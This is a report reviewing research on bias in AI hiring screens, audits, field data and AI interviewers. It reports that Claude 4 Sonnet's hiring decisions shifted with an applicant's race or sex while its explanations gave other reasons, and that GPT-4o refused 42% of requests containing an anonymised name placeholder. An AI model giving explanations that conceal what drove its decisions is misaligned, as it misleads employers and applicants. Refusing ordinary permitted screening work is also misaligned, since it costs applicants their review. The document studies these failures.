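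Changing the order of the list is useful even for an employer that is not worried about bias, because an applicant's chances should not depend on their place in it. It may also reduce group differences if the usual order is alphabetical, since surnames in some ethnic groups start with certain letters more often. But if a model consistently prefers one group, changing the order will not help.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

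The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Earlier studies had found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that it could fail when the request looked more like real hiring. They wrote or borrowed four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long explanation of why favoring any group is wrong. They then tested pairs of real IT résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex, and changed the rest of the request step by step:

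1. In a bare test with an anti-bias instruction, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four freely available models.
2. They added the name of a company, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.
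3. They asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, and the gap disappeared.
4. They told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and the gap returned.

The gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female candidates. Meta's careers page included passages about people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, but removing them made little difference.

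Part of the increase may come from the models becoming more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the bare test and 40% in the realistic one, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to show a preference. The 11-point gap in the realistic test means the odds of an interview were about 1.6 times as high for Black candidates. At an 87% acceptance rate, the same odds ratio would produce a gap of about 5 points. The gap in the bare test was only 2 points, so the company details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as making it easier to see.

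The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its explanations never mentioned either as a reason. In one case, it recommended interviewing a Black woman and described her military IT experience as transferable. It rejected a white man with the same résumé, giving his lack of experience at modern technology companies as one reason. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

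Later tests also found little benefit from instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese-style résumés and found that women's names raised scores by 0.16 points on a 10-point scale. Telling the models to ignore names and sex reduced this to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the salary test by Keita and colleagues, asking models to act as senior experts widened the gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others.

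Asking for reasons is no more reliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that neither asking for reasons nor including a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced differences by gender. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An employer might mistake this for greater care, but it does not make the decisions more equal. The paper's measure of bias was based on p-values, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so it cannot show precisely how much each prompt helped.

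Nobody appears to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's experiment on the leading models of 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found no significant gaps, but their short requests were closer to the bare test.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. Each layer of a language model represents a word as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If texts about Black and white people tend to produce points in different places, the line from one group's average point to the other's gives a "race direction".

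The edit can be pictured on a map where the east–west direction represents race and the north–south direction represents everything else, including skills. It moves every point to the same longitude, halfway between the two groups' averages, and leaves its latitude unchanged. Later layers then receive almost no information about race from the east–west direction.

The researchers found the race and sex directions using invented scenarios instead of the résumés in their test. For each direction, they did the following at every layer:

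1. They averaged the model's numbers for each group, which gave r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the direction u.
3. They calculated how far each average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved each point v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

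Here v·u is the point's position along the direction u. In two dimensions, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' averages lie at 7 and 3 along it, so b is 5. The point (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The edit moves it by −2 along u, to (3.8, 3.4), which lies at 5. Its position at right angles to u does not change.

The edit reduced every gap to less than 2.5 percentage points, including the 11-point gap for Mistral, and most to less than 1. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only sign of race. The models had favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or region, but an edit based on race would probably not remove a preference for those.

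The cost varied between models. Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Applicants accepted before | Applicants accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
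| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias. This is doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 percentage points after the edit. If a model closes a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by accepting more of the disadvantaged group, its overall acceptance rate rises by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient overall. MMLU does not measure how well a model judges résumés, so an employer would need to test that separately.

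The method is promising because it worked across different companies and instructions, unlike the anti-bias prompts. But Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier experiment in which a similar edit removed only about half the bias and did not transfer well to new prompts. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing an internal direction associated with expertise also affected hiring rates. A careless edit could therefore change how a model judges skill. An employer also needs access to a model's internal numbers to make such an edit, which it has with a model it downloads. With a commercial chatbot, the developer would have to make the edit.

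### Removing names and other clues

An employer can hide applicants' names whichever model it uses. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each name with a placeholder, the advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to 0.004. This was inevitable, because the men's and women's résumés were identical except for the names. The result confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show that hiding them would work on real résumés, which contain other clues to gender.

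The filter also unexpectedly caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so an employer that added the filter without testing it could have lost many applications.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer ethnicity and sex from résumés without names. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The 18 models could identify the intended ethnic group almost perfectly, and the languages listed were enough for them to do so. They could also infer the person's sex from activities and hobbies.

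Deleting the list of languages would not solve this. Chen and Xiao listed the same language, English, for every candidate, and the models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. The models were always right when the text contained explicit clues. With subtle clues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

A model that can identify someone's background does not necessarily treat them differently. In Chen and Xiao's test, the scores hardly changed. In Singapore, however, Tan and colleagues found gaps between the most and least successful groups that averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese and white men generally did best, while Malay and Indian women were among the lowest-ranked. The researchers tested each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position cannot explain the gaps in the direct comparisons. Asking the models for a short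 explanation did not reliably reduce the gaps.

Some of the clues in Singapore, such as membership of a robotics club, could also suggest useful skills. But in a smaller test that changed only the language, all four models chose the Chinese version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model that favored minorities in American tests will do so everywhere.

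An employer could delete the whole activities and interests section from résumés. It would have to do this for every applicant, because models tended to choose fuller résumés. When Chen and Xiao had models choose between two otherwise identical résumés, the models picked the one with this section about 60% of the time. Deleting the section would also remove relevant volunteer work, which may be the best evidence that an applicant with little paid experience can do the job.

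### Retraining and purpose-built hiring models

Changing the post-training data might correct a source of the problem, such as the shortage of examples about disability that Wang and colleagues found. But nobody appears to have published hiring results for a model retrained this way, so there is no measured effect to compare with the other remedies.

Another option is a model trained specifically for hiring. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared such a model, Match Score, with nine general language models. They work for Eightfold, which sells Match Score and which two applicants later sued over its scores. They used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and counted a score at or above each model's median as a pass. Some of the results were:

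| Model | Accuracy (AUROC) | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only general model with a racial ratio above 0.8. Since no model saw the names, the gaps must come from the rest of the résumés, including any real differences in qualifications. Match Score was both more accurate and more equal, so an employer may not have to choose between accuracy and equality.

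The comparison favored Eightfold's product in several ways. Match Score had been trained on hiring data, while the general models received one set of instructions and no extra training. The study defined accuracy as correctly predicting whether an applicant had received an interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, its accuracy would partly reflect its influence on them. Eightfold also chose the data, and the study includes no models from 2026.

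The lowest ratio can also mislead readers about which groups are far apart. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants. Its lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native Americans with Asians, while the ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.96. An independent test that gave every model the same training data would show whether Match Score's advantage comes from its design or from that data.

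None of these studies tried a remedy during real hiring. The researchers tested instructions, name removal and internal edits on fictitious applicants or old résumés, and Eightfold scored its applications after employers had made their decisions. The results therefore cannot show whether a remedy would change who gets a job, especially if recruiters can overrule the model.

### What a sound audit must include

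An auditor should test the whole product. Roy and colleagues argue that whether a screen is ready for use depends on the model, instructions, output format and permissions together. The audit should also cover the software that reads the résumé, any filter that hides names, and the rule for choosing whom to interview. Testing only the filter or only the model would not have revealed GPT-4o's refusals. If the vendor replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the old audit may no longer apply.

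The request should include the employer's real job descriptions, company information and number of interview slots. Testing should also cover the full range of jobs, because a test of only entry-level jobs could miss two patterns that Wang and colleagues found. The models' preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations, and the penalty for disability was larger where disabled workers were more common.

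The auditor should test several formats, including every kind of output the employer uses. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men but recommended only slightly more managerial jobs to them. A score is better for detecting a small bias, which may not change a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still recommended the candidate every time. The yes-or-no answer is also useful because it shows whether a bias changes the outcome.

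That example also shows why the auditor needs to change the qualifications as well as the names, since a useless screen can still produce equal results for every group. In another of Roy and colleagues' tests, models had to check a résumé for particular qualifications. The rate at which they noticed that a required qualification was missing ranged from 26% to 87%.

An auditor can test whether an audit detects bias by instructing a copy of the screening model to take a few points off one group's scores. If the audit misses this planted gap, then finding no bias in the real model is little evidence that it is unbiased. The planted gap should be no larger than the smallest gap that would matter to the employer.

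The auditor should vary the order of candidates, give each group equally strong applications in every part of the test, and repeat some requests unchanged. In the Japanese study, 17% of pairs of identical requests got different scores, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of bias. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames linked to caste, but some individual cases still showed large differences. With the same two qualifications removed from their applications, "Pooja Nadar" scored 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" scored 78, while other cases went the opposite way.

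The auditor should also vary colleges, languages and activities, because these can reveal a person's group, as names can. The auditor still needs the selection rates for the employer's real applicants, which can reveal disparities that a paired test misses.

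## Evidence from hiring systems in use, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can use invented résumés to test how a model might treat applicants, but to study what happened to real applicants, they need records that vendors and employers seldom release. Two large studies published in 2025 and 2026 used such records, with mixed results. One analyzed millions of applications screened by a single vendor and found racial gaps at many positions. The other randomly assigned applicants to an AI or a human interviewer and found that those interviewed by the AI were more likely to get job offers and stay in the job.

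### Four million applications screened by games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants by having them play online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block or change their findings.

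Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics does the following:

1. It collects the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job for that employer.
2. It adds results from random people in its database as a contrast.
3. It trains a model to tell the two sets apart, and tries to remove bias before release. Outside researchers whom pymetrics funded checked seven models and found that the training had constrained all of them to avoid adverse impact.
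4. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and recommends those who score above 0.5.

The games contain no names, universities or hobbies, so they lack most of the proxies found in résumés. But the model still learns from the people an employer has already hired.

On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8% as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, because some employers used three or five grades instead of a yes or no. The researchers also cite a study with fewer applications, in which 18% to 31% of people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist.

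### How pooled results hide gaps

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.525 divided by 0.583, or 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled the company's results in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

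Pooling treats 156 employers as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The warehouse screen passes 80 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, and the finance screen passes 40 and 60. Across both jobs, each group has 120 passes from 200 applications, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1. But the ratio is 0.67 for Black applicants on the finance screen and 0.75 for white applicants on the warehouse screen. Both gaps are statistically significant.

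Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated impact ratios separately for each position where at least 30 applicants from a group had stated their race:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
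| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About a tenth of the positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these received 26% of all applications from Black people. (Stanford HAI's summary incorrectly describes the 26% as a share of applicants.) Almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If every group had passed at the rate of the most successful group at these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

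With 772 tests, chance alone would make some positions look biased. The researchers corrected for this with a method that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it identifies, or roughly four of the 82. Without the correction, the count would be 136 positions, or 17.6%.

Chance also affects the ratios because each group's rate is compared with that of whichever group did best at that position, and sometimes that group was just lucky. Even white applicants have an average ratio of 0.96 across positions, instead of 1. The average for Black applicants is 0.84, and comparing it with 0.96 gives a better idea of the gap than comparing it with 1.

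The pooled ratio describes the vendor's overall effect, but it cannot show whether a particular employer's screen is lawful. New York City's audit rules appear to let auditors combine data from many employers, so a published ratio could hide gaps at individual employers.

### Limits of the pymetrics data

About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Applicants who stated their race may also have differed from those who didn't, which could make the ratios too high or too low.

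The data are also international. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The American threshold is a convenient measure for all these positions, but many of them fall under other countries' laws.

The researchers had no measure of job performance, so they could not check whether the games predicted it, or whether another model could have predicted it equally well with smaller gaps. An American employer might be able to justify some of the 82 screens as job-related.

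Recruiters also did not judge the same applicants without the software. Bommasani and colleagues mention that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of the jobs in their experiment. Comparing that figure with the 10.6% for pymetrics does not show whether the games were fairer than recruiters, because the 7% comes from a paired test of equivalent résumés, while the 10.6% comes from real people whose abilities may have differed.

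The models were not language models, and the records end in 2022. The records are good evidence that a vendor's models can still have adverse impact at many positions after the vendor has tried to remove bias and published a reassuring pooled result. They do not show how common this problem is in the language models that employers now use.

### Rejection by every employer

A mistaken rejection does less harm if the next employer makes its own decision. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, could take away that second chance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, pointed out that human employers often agree about applicants, but that their needs, prejudices and tastes vary enough for different people to get through at different companies. They proposed measuring the loss of this variety with a ratio:

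homogenization = share of people who fail every screen / share who would fail every screen if the decisions were independent

A value of 1 means that failing one screen does not change the chance of failing the next. In tests on standard datasets, models that shared training data reliably had higher values. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it, so two employers that use the same language model will not necessarily reject the same people.

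In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied to four positions failed all four screens. If each screen had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% (0.418⁴) would have failed all four.

That calculation is too simple, because some positions reject far more people than others. The researchers' baseline uses the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to. They also used such a baseline in a simulation, for which pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. The least successful applicant passed 52. When the researchers assumed that people would apply only to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing every screen to below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

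At a constant rejection rate of 41.8%, only eight applications would be needed, not ten, so 3% is probably too low an estimate of the share of applicants that four independent screens would all reject. A rate between 46% and 50% would fit the figure of ten, and at that rate all four screens would reject 5% to 6% of applicants. If the real applications were similar to the simulated ones, the observed 10% is about twice what chance would produce, rather than three times.

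The difference grows as people apply to more positions. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, about 21 (4%) failed every screen. If the decisions had been independent at those rates, at most one person would have. But 84% of applicants in the records applied only once, so few people could have faced this problem through pymetrics alone.

Part of the cause is that pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so one bad session may affect later applications too. At least 42 models were used for positions at more than one company. People who applied to two companies using the same model got exactly the same score from both, though this happened to very few people. More often, the companies used different models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

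Rejecting the same person repeatedly can be correct. If the games measure an ability every employer needs, people who lack it should be rejected repeatedly more often than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the repeatedly rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

The researchers compared the records with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent fictitious applications to more than 100 large companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard from no employer closely matched the share expected if employers had decided independently. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% heard nothing, compared with an expected 33.3%. The researchers conclude that repeated rejection beyond what chance would produce may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening.

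This contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to agree on who was better. Real applicants vary much more, so human recruiters might also reject the same ones repeatedly. Following real people who apply both to employers that share a vendor and to employers that don't would give a fairer comparison.

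Even so, any mistake spreads further when employers share a vendor. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told the Financial Times that a dominant vendor's quirks can affect a whole sector in a way that was not possible before (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

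### Why mistakes against a group can last

Because employers never find out how the people they reject would have performed, some errors last much longer than others.

Suppose 60% of applicants from each of two groups, A and B, would do a job well. An employer has had 100 employees from group A, of whom 60 did well, but only five from group B, of whom two did well. In a group of five, two or fewer would do well about 32% of the time by chance. The employer's software predicts a success rate of 60% for group A and 40% for group B, and passes only people with a predicted rate of at least 50%.

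The employer now hires 100 people a year from group A and none from group B. After five years, its records show that 360 of 600 people from group A did well, while the record for group B is still two out of five. The software also looks accurate, because it predicted that 60% of the people it passed would succeed, and 60% did.

If all five people from group B had done well instead, the software would have overestimated the group, and the employer would have hired more of its members and discovered the true rate. Further hiring tends to correct an error in a group's favor in this way, but an error against the group can last indefinitely.

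The employer can correct the software's estimate by hiring some people it would reject. If the employer hired 20 more people from group B and 12 did well, the group's record would be 14 successes out of 25 hires, or 56%, which is above the cutoff. The exploring model that Li, Raymond and Bergman tested is designed to select some of these applicants. Inconsistent recruiters also select some by accident.

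The pymetrics method can have the same problem because it uses current employees as its examples of success. People whom a model screens out never become employees, so their game results cannot be used to correct the next model.

Like other repairs, the constraint that pymetrics used in training may stop working when the applicants change. Pymetrics trained its models on employees and random players, who may differ from the people who later apply for a particular job. This may be one reason its adjusted models still showed adverse impact, although Bommasani and colleagues could not see enough of the development process to test this explanation.

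Such changes are less likely to be noticed when the vendor and employer divide the work. pymetrics could collect applicants' race only if the employer allowed it, and the employer knew its applicants but had not built the model. A vendor can then assume that employers monitor their own hiring, and an employer can take the vendor's pooled results as proof that its own screen is fair. The dispute over applicant data in the Workday lawsuit showed a similar gap. A contract could fix this by stating who calculates the impact ratios for each position, how often, and who must act on a bad result.

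### People who review biased recommendations

Employers often rely on human review to catch hiring software's mistakes. University of Washington researcher Kyra Wilson cited a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). Review can only help if people sometimes disagree with the software for good reasons.

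Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

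Everyone did the first round without AI. In later rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers had invented these recommendations, but based the moderate bias on tests of real matching models. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| AI recommendations | Share that favored white candidates | Chance that a participant chose two white candidates |
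|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference on their own, but copied a moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. When the bias was complete, they resisted it only slightly. The results for low-paid jobs were similar.

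The 75% figure is easier to judge as an impact ratio. If three-quarters of reviewers choose two white candidates and one other, and the rest choose one white candidate and two others, 87.5% of white candidates and 62.5% of the others get interviews. The ratio is 0.71, which would fail the four-fifths rule even though a person made every decision.

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still changed their choices when the AI strongly favored one group. Those who took an Implicit Association Test about race and status beforehand were about 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

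The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters follow such advice. The four main candidates were equally good, so to any one participant, following the AI seemed a harmless way to break a tie. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nobody had to work with the person they chose. But recruiters also have to decide quickly between similar candidates, and a reviewer who sees only one shortlist can't easily notice a pattern that appears across hundreds.

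Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 searches by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at a list of AI recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip it. Their own searches produced lists that were fairer to men and women than the AI's list. The lists were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

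The recruiters' working methods may explain the difference. They viewed an average of 106 résumés for each job and contacted 23 people, so the AI's suggestions were only a starting point. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and sex. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, based partly on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The combined method may therefore have done better because they used it for different jobs. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

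Better software may make human review worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. When the AI was good, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which people who worked from algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who made decisions without them.

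An employer can check whether its reviewers make a difference by recording how often they overrule the software and comparing impact ratios before and after review. It could also ask reviewers to write down their own choice before they see the software's. Applicants may like human review even if it changes little. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organization if a manager reviewed the decision.

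### AI interviewers for customer service jobs

The best evidence in favor of AI in hiring comes from a system that interviewed applicants and left hiring decisions to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. From March to June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

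The AI interviewed applicants by telephone, told them at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job.

More than half of the recruiters who answered a survey expected the AI to conduct worse interviews, and only 15% expected it to lead to more job offers. The results were better than they predicted:

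| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. All three increases are much too large to be due to chance.

Among people who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of the others. This suggests that recruiters were not just being more lenient with applicants they had not interviewed themselves, since lower standards should have reduced retention. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

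The AI seems to have collected better information. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because an applicant did not meet a requirement. Asking everyone the same questions leaves an interviewer less room to treat people differently, although the AI could still adapt its follow-up questions.

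In a survey after the interview, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Because applicants were randomly assigned to an interviewer, this is more informative than an ordinary opinion poll. If the type of interviewer made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and it asked many other questions. It also recorded applicants' perceptions rather than comparing job offers to men and women. Recruiters made the final decision in both groups, so any bias at that stage could remain.

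Applicants found the AI interviewer less natural than a person but were just as willing to recommend the company. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and technical failures disrupted 7% of the AI's interviews. These failures may have affected people with certain accents or speech disabilities more than others, so employers should compare failure rates between groups and offer a human interview to anyone who needs one.

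The experiment involved one recruitment company and entry-level jobs that needed good spoken English. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian said AI interviews were probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. The company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study.

Other field evidence suggests that AI interviews can improve selection. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This is a large gain in identifying strong candidates, but it doesn't show whether demographic groups had more equal chances.

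When PSG Global Solutions let applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. An employer could therefore treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which using the choice this way helps employers and strong applicants but leaves weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would. The choice could also become a proxy for a protected trait if disabled applicants or people with certain accents tend to prefer one kind of interviewer. An employer that offers a choice should hide it from the recruiters who make the decision, though that would be difficult if they have to listen to the recording.
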